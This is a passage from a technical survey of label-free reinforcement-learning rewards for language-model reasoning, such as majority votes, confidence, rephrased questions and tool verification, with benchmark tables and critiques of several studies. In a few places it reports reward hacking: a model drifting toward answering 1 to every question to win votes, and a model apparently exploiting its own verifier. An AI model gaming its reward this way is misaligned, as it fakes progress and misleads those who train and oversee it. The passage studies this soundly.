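Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat putting worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. According to Gupta and Joshi, MATH scores can also shift by up to 10 points depending on how the scoring program extracts the answers.

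The original papers on intrinsic rewards met some of these conditions. Zuo and colleagues tested TTRL on both Qwen and Llama models, and Agarwal and colleagues did the same with entropy rewards. The CoVo experiments also used both model families, and the Intuitor experiments added OLMo. The main results for SRT and EMPO come from Qwen models. The CoVo baselines included worked examples in the prompt, as did the EMPO baselines on MMLU-Pro. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* took the strictest approach to contamination by pretraining a model on decontaminated data.

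These papers mainly compare their methods with training on an answer key or with other intrinsic rewards. These comparisons show how much of the supervised gain a method recovers, but rewarding answers by coin flip recovered 74% of that gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* did include random rewards on some models, and the best confidence reward did not always beat them. On Qwen2.5-Math models and older benchmarks, a gain without a random-reward comparison is weak evidence that the intrinsic reward tracked correctness.

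However, coin flips can't explain the difference in maj@64 that Wilson and colleagues measured between the vote and the answer key, or why different confidence formulas systematically lead to short or repetitive text. The reward does shape training, but how much of the early improvement it caused is less certain.

### Which models improve with intrinsic rewards?

Rahman and colleagues compared majority votes, self-certainty and an answer key as rewards on 1,024 problems each from mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made lasting gains from majority votes, and it did so on both mathematics and science. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. It did better in the Intuitor experiments, but many of those results came from a single pass through MATH, and Rahman and colleagues trained for longer.

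When Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight mathematics problems with an answer key, Llama improved less than Qwen even though its responses stayed more varied. Too little exploration therefore does not seem to explain Llama's smaller gain. They then used a language model to judge whether the reasoning in each response supported its final answer, which they call faithfulness. Among correct responses to mathematics problems, Llama's reasoning supported the answer much less often than Qwen's. This suggests that Llama was memorising answers to the training problems and writing reasoning that had little to do with them.

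In the other subjects, faithfulness alone did not separate the models. Nearly all of them scored high on science, and Llama and Qwen scored about the same on graph puzzles. In all three subjects, the best model stood out for the variety of its faithful responses. Rahman and colleagues present faithfulness as something to check before training, but they compared too few models to show how well it would predict the outcome for a new one.

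Their experiment on Llama-3.2-3B is stronger evidence because it changes the model's preparation directly. They started from the base model, with or without further mathematical pretraining, and fine-tuned it on either full reasoning or only the final solutions. The table shows the results of then training each version with majority votes.

| Preparation | Fine-tuned on solutions only | Fine-tuned on full reasoning |
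|---|---|---|
| Base model | No improvement | Modest gains |
| Base model with more mathematical pretraining | No improvement | Largest gains |

Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model did not improve either. Training on examples of full reasoning was therefore essential here, and the additional pretraining helped only when combined with it. Both kinds of fine-tuning used the same problems, but the full-reasoning examples contained about four times as many tokens. Fine-tuning on full reasoning also made the model's reasoning more faithful.

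This preparation depends on labels. Rahman and colleagues kept only reasoning that ended in the correct answer, so labels had already influenced the model's training before the label-free stage began. The same is true of any model whose developer used RLVR or filtered solutions for correctness. For these models, "unsupervised" describes only the last stage of training.

He and colleagues compared how long models could train on a majority-vote reward before collapsing, and their results partly fit this picture. Llama models collapsed more readily than Qwen models, and base models sooner than fine-tuned versions, as expected if preparation matters. But size had no simple effect, since the smaller of two Qwen3 base models lasted longer. Shao and colleagues found that smaller models were less likely to benefit from spurious rewards, and suggest that larger ones retain more from pretraining. The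 two results are compatible because a larger model can have more to gain and still collapse earlier.

There is little evidence from large models. Rahman and colleagues used models with up to 8 billion parameters, and Intuitor's developers used models with up to 14 billion. The 32-billion-parameter QwQ improved in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but its rewards were random, so we can't tell from that run whether votes or confidence would be reliable at that size. The findings on intrinsic rewards come mostly from Qwen models with fewer than 10 billion parameters working on contest mathematics, and extending them to much larger models is guesswork.

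## Does making the reward more accurate improve results?

Masking every wrong vote prevents collapse, but identifying the wrong votes requires an answer key. Researchers have therefore tried changes to the majority-vote reward that don't need one, and most report benchmark averages two to five points above TTRL's. These changes could raise scores by making fewer rewards wrong, by making the remaining errors less coherent, or by slowing the model's drift towards agreement so that the same number of training steps does less damage. Benchmark scores alone aren't enough to determine which of these explains the gain.

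### Voting on a rephrased question

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, stop each group of rollouts from choosing its own label. Their first version, Co-rewarding-I, uses two wordings of every question:

1. The model samples one group of rollouts for the original question and another for the rephrased one.
2. A program takes a majority vote in each group.
3. Rollouts for the original question earn 1 if they match the majority answer to the rephrased question, and the other way round.
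4. GRPO computes advantages within each group and updates the model on both.

Suppose the model's majority answer to the octagon question is 28, but a different wording makes it 20, which is correct. The swap gives the original group the correct label and the rephrased group the wrong one. Without the swap it would be the other way around, so swapping can't change the average label accuracy of the two groups at any given step. It does change the incentive, because a group no longer earns full reward just by agreeing with itself. This makes it harder for the model to reach the exploit of answering 1 to every question, but doesn't rule it out, because those answers would still earn full reward in both wordings.

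Co-rewarding-II takes its labels from a "teacher", a copy of the model whose parameters are a moving average of the trained model's. The teacher follows the model quickly at first and hardly at all by the end of training. If the model began to answer 1 to everything, the teacher's votes would still go to the earlier answers, and answers of 1 would mostly get no reward until the teacher caught up. The lag also has a drawback, because in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, labels from an older model produced much less of the update that an answer key would produce.

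When trained on MATH with a plain vote, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 58.6% across four mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 60.3% with either version, the same as with an answer key. Most of the gain from rephrasing came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, where accuracy rose from 89.8% to 93.7%. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 15.8% to 15.1%.

Other teams did not reproduce Co-rewarding's advantage over voting. *SpeCal* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) retrained Qwen3-8B-Base with the teacher version and measured 40.9% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.7% for TTRL. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, the rephrasing version averaged 52.5% on Qwen3-8B, while TTRL averaged 58.2%. Both teams were promoting rival methods, but they had no obvious reason to favour TTRL over Co-rewarding.

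### When correct answers die out

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems through TTRL. Across three models and two benchmarks, 44.5% of problems were solvable from the start and stayed that way, 21.6% deteriorated in accuracy, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The deterioration was concentrated in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where it affected 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

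On the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up failing or doing worse on, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none in the last third of training. Lin and colleagues call the period before the correct answers disappear the extinction window. Some decline was guaranteed because these problems were selected for ending badly, so the result shows how quickly their correct answers disappeared, not how often voting eliminates correct answers in general.

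The study's warning signal is the flip rate, the share of recent steps at which the winning answer to a problem changed. It can be computed without an answer key. The flip rate peaks while several answers are competing and falls once one of them dominates, in the same way whether that answer is right or wrong.

Their method, TTRL-Guard, responds to the flip rate in three ways. It reduces the weight of problems whose winner keeps changing, gives a small reward to runners-up with at least a quarter of the votes, and randomly skips updates on problems that were once contested but now look settled. According to the abstract, the first change reduces the weight when the flip rate declines. The formula instead reduces it when the flip rate rises, because it multiplies the update by a factor that includes $1 - \lambda \cdot \text{FR}$, where FR is the flip rate. It therefore weakens training while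 correct answers are still common. In one run, they made up 41.1% of samples when the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it collapsed. The formula can still help by delaying the point at which one answer takes over, but it does not identify the correct answer.

Compared with TTRL, TTRL-Guard raised the average over four benchmarks from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the average rose from 24.1% to 29.2%, and the share of problems that deteriorated fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. This drop is direct evidence that the method preserved correct answers. However, the gain in Llama's average score depends on a weak baseline. Lin and colleagues report 52.1% for TTRL on MATH-500 with this model, while *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports 61.6%. With the higher figure, TTRL would beat TTRL-Guard on that benchmark,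 and the average gain would shrink from 5.1 points to 2.7.

### Weighting the votes or the updates

SCOPE, the method in *Beyond Majority Voting*, weights each rollout's vote by its confidence, which it computes for each reasoning step and then averages. If three rollouts answer 28 and two answer 20, then 20 wins when its rollouts are on average more than 1.5 times as confident. The weighting corrects a wrong label only if correct rollouts are more confident on that question. In Wilson and colleagues' comparison, a vote weighted by self-certainty produced three times as many wrong rewards as an unweighted vote.

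SCOPE also divides the rollouts into subgroups and chooses each subgroup's label from a separate random sample of the votes. When two answers have similar numbers of votes, different subgroups may get different labels. This makes the reward less all-or-nothing, much as EMPO's graded reward does, and should slow sharpening even if the labels are no more accurate. The average over four benchmarks rose by 1.8 to 4.4 points on four models. In Lin and colleagues' tests, SCOPE beat TTRL on two of three models and was 0.3 points behind on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

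SpeCal leaves the labels alone and changes how much each rollout counts. It averages the model's internal activations over a response to get one vector per rollout, then measures how far the vectors in a group spread out and in how many directions. The weight of the group is

$$w_G = m_G \exp\left(-\frac{(\eta_G - 0.45)^2}{2 \times 0.25^2}\right)$$

where $m_G$ is the amount of spread and $\eta_G$ is the effective number of directions as a share of the maximum. Eight rollouts can spread in at most seven directions, so the formula favours groups that use about three. Within a group, a rollout counts for more if it differs from the average in directions in which the other rollouts also vary.

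All of these weights are positive, so a correct rollout that loses the vote still has a negative advantage. Even so, SpeCal raised the average of Qwen3-8B-Base from 42.7% to 45.6%, and that of a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 47.9% to 50.3%. Removing any one of its three components lowered the average by 1.1 to 1.4 points. If wrong votes tend to come from groups with unusual geometry, the weights may reduce the influence of those votes. They may also just keep the model from training too hard on groups that already agree.

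*Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) moves further away from making the reward accurate. Its method, FREIA, rewards the most common answer when the rollouts agree and gives rare answers a bonus when they don't. Rarity isn't evidence of correctness, but the bonus discourages early agreement.

The table gives one result for each method. The benchmarks differ between rows, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

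| Method | What changes | Model | Plain vote | With the change | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-rewarding-I | Labels come from a rephrased question | Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.6 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| SCOPE | Confident rollouts get more votes | Qwen3-8B | 58.2 | 62.2 | – |
| TTRL-Guard | Contested problems count less | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.3 | 45.5 | – |
| SpeCal | Activations set the weight of each update | Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.7 | 45.6 | 46.7 |
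| FREIA | Rare answers earn a bonus | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 38.1 | 38.5 | 38.3 |

### Buying a few true labels

Another option is to pay for some true answers. Adding them for a random 20% of problems had almost no effect in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, so the study also developed a way to choose, called CARE. At each training step, CARE does the following:

1. It takes a majority vote on every problem in the batch.
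2. A small neural network estimates the probability that each vote is right, using the model's activations, the spread of the answers and the response lengths.
3. CARE keeps the most trusted votes as labels (25% of problems, or 10% for the smallest model) and scales down their advantages according to the estimated probability.
4. For the remaining problems, a second network estimates the Corrective Advantage Gap, here the length of the difference between the vote's list of advantages and the key's.
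5. CARE buys the true answer to the 20% of problems with the largest expected gaps and discards the rest.
6. Both networks learn from the newly bought answers.

In the octagon group with five votes for 28, suppose 28 is wrong. The gap then depends only on how many of the other three rollouts are correct. It is 2.83 for none, 4.88 for one, 5.28 for two and 5.66 for all three. If the second network gives these cases probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the expected gap is 4.01. CARE ranks problems by their expected gap.

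The table compares several ways of using the same 20% budget. "Least confident" means the problems whose responses had the lowest average token probability. "Largest true gap" uses the answer key to choose, which would be impossible in practice. In both columns, the remaining problems keep their majority votes. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Votes only | Least confident | Largest true gap | CARE | All true answers |
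|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.2 | 22.2 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.0 | 32.7 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.5 | 36.2 | 39.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 26.3 | 26.3 | 27.6 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Labeling the examples where the model was least confident did not help much. This approach can miss examples where the model is confidently wrong, and it may include some where the uncertain vote is already right, so the true answer changes nothing.

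CARE beat selection by true gap on every model, although it had to estimate the gaps. Its advantage therefore probably comes from how it treats problems whose answers it doesn't buy. The problems it discards make up 55% of the whole batch for the larger models and 70% for the smallest. Other selection methods also improved when they trained only on the bought answers and ignored the votes.

In an experiment on knights-and-knaves puzzles, CARE kept no votes for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, so the method became ordinary RLVR on a selected fifth of the problems. The model scored 21.0%, compared with 20.9% when trained on the true answers to all the problems and 3.6% when trained on votes.

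CARE requests true answers only for votes that its first network rates as unreliable. If the network wrongly rates a vote as reliable, CARE has no true answer with which to detect the mistake at that step. The comparison also lacks a baseline that saves labels by starting answer-key training from an early label-free checkpoint.

### Can a model check its own answers?

He et al. tested a reward that does not depend on how common an answer is or how probable its tokens are. They used Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, it can make 26 from 3, 5 and 7 as 3 × 7 + 5. Finding an expression can take a long search, but checking one takes a few calculations. The model wrote an expression, then was prompted to verify it, and its judgment of whether the expression was correct became the reward.

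They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. Both reached much higher accuracy with self-verification than with mean log-probability as the reward. Reward accuracy fell around step 200, which He and colleagues attribute to the model trying to exploit its own verifier. It then recovered and settled above 50%, while the true reward kept rising. Under a majority-vote reward, a long fall in reward accuracy had usually ended in collapse.

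The recovery in reward accuracy is weak evidence that the verifier improved. If the verifier accepted every expression, reward accuracy would equal the share of correct expressions, so it would rise whenever the model improved. A reward accuracy just above 50% could therefore come from a verifier that accepts almost everything. The verifier must have rejected some expressions during training, because equal rewards would have produced no updates. Separate rates of false acceptance and false rejection would show how well it distinguished correct expressions from incorrect ones.

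The comparison also uses a weak baseline, since mean log-probability was among the least stable rewards in He and colleagues' other experiments. A majority vote would have been a stronger one, but it doesn't suit Countdown well because a puzzle can have several correct expressions.

The result depended on the verification prompt. One prompt listed four checks, such as whether the expression used every number once and equalled the target. The other also told the model not to look for its own solution and to reject missing or malformed expressions immediately. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned only with the second prompt. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B learned with both, starting above 60% and finishing above 80%. Before this training, it was more accurate than the base model was afterwards. He et al. conclude that self-verification requires a model that follows instructions well.

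They classify self-verification as an external reward because it relies on checking being easier than solving. By the definition used here, it is intrinsic because the model produces the verdict. It does add information that a vote lacks, since a model may often write a wrong expression and still notice the error when it recalculates the result. But training can also change the verifier's judgment, whereas it would not change a program that evaluates arithmetic. The same misconception can also affect both the solution and the check.

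A program can check Countdown answers using only the numbers and the target, without an answer key. He et al. used such a program for monitoring and for their comparison run with correct rewards. Self-verification would be more valuable on tasks that lack such a program, but checking answers to those tasks may also be harder for the model.

### Votes backed by running code

T³RL, the method in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, weights votes by checking rollouts with code. A second language model turns each rollout's calculations into a short Python program. If running the program gives the rollout's answer, the rollout counts as verified and gets five votes instead of one. In the octagon group with the wrong majority, verifying one of the two rollouts for 20 would give that answer six votes, more than the five from unverified rollouts for 28.

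However, running the code works best for catching arithmetic errors and doesn't necessarily test the reasoning behind the calculation. If a rollout mistakenly counts an octagon's sides as diagonals, it can correctly calculate 8 × 7 / 2 = 28, and a faithful Python translation of its reasoning will also return 28.

T³RL beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks, though many of the differences were within the variation between runs. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, from 48.9% to 50.9% on AMC and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. With 16 rollouts, T³RL reached 20.0% on AIME, more than TTRL did with 64. Extra rollouts reduce only sampling error, so this suggests verification also corrected some answers the model systematically preferred.

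The tool accounted for only part of the gain. When a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model judged the rollouts without running any code, AIME accuracy was 18.3%, about halfway between TTRL and the full method. With a 7-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy was 20.0% without code and 21.7% with it. Giving the trained model direct access to Python while keeping the plain vote made results worse, so access to a tool alone is not enough.

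The study also used each model as its own verifier, with access to the tool, so that no mathematical knowledge could come from a second model.

| Model | TTRL | Verifies itself | Separate verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 | 16.7 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3 | 16.9 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 | 39.8 | 40.0 |

Self-verification produced less than a fifth of the gain for the first model but nearly all of it for two others. The separate verifier solved only 1.7% of AIME problems itself, so it was probably not supplying answers. However, it was trained for programming, which a mathematics model may be weak at.

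Verification changed the winning answer on 5.4% of problems on AIME, 10.8% on AMC and 12.9% on MATH-500. These figures count every change, whether or not the new answer was correct, and the largest gain in score came on AIME, where changes were rarest. The verifier's judgments were right only about 73% of the time. If that figure comes from AIME rollouts, rejecting every rollout would have been more accurate, because at most about a fifth of them were correct. A noisy verifier can still improve the vote if it accepts correct rollouts at a higher rate than wrong ones. Counting only verified rollouts was less reliable than giving them extra votes, and a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters made the labels less stable than they were under plain voting.

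The method helped much more on knights-and-knaves puzzles with two characters. The verifier translated each puzzle into logical constraints, and a solver tested whether the proposed answer satisfied them. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5%, whereas TTRL lowered it to 48.6%. If the verifier translates the puzzle correctly, the solver checks the answer against the puzzle instead of repeating the rollout's calculation. This is the clearest case of an outside check correcting a mistake that many rollouts share.

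### Fewer errors or a slower collapse?

The gains from true labels and outside tools are the best evidence that reducing errors improves results. But true labels for randomly chosen examples did not help, while discarding doubtful votes helped a great deal. Perhaps a few wrong votes cause most of the harm, or most wrong votes must be removed before training becomes stable.

Co-rewarding-I and SpeCal don't initially make the labels more accurate. Co-rewarding-I swaps labels between two wordings of a question, which leaves their average accuracy unchanged, and SpeCal keeps every label. Any immediate benefit must come from which rollouts the labels reward or how much each update counts. TTRL-Guard and SCOPE's subgroups also weaken the pressure towards a single answer, so slower collapse likely explains part of their gains.

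Later in training, it is hard to tell whether a repaired reward is correcting labels or only slowing collapse. A model that collapses more slowly keeps producing better votes, so its label accuracy will be higher even if the repair never corrected a label. A fairer test would apply the plain and repaired rewards to the same rollouts from the same model and count the errors in each. Comparing each run at its best checkpoint would show whether the repair raises peak performance or only delays the decline. CARE aims to compare runs at their peaks, so its advantage does not come only from the other runs having collapsed by the end.

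Several of these methods may improve results by making errors less coherent. For instance, a lagging teacher should stop votes on unrelated problems from all moving to the same answer at once. Testing this explanation would require comparing the gradients of the errors, as Wilson and colleagues did for the plain vote.
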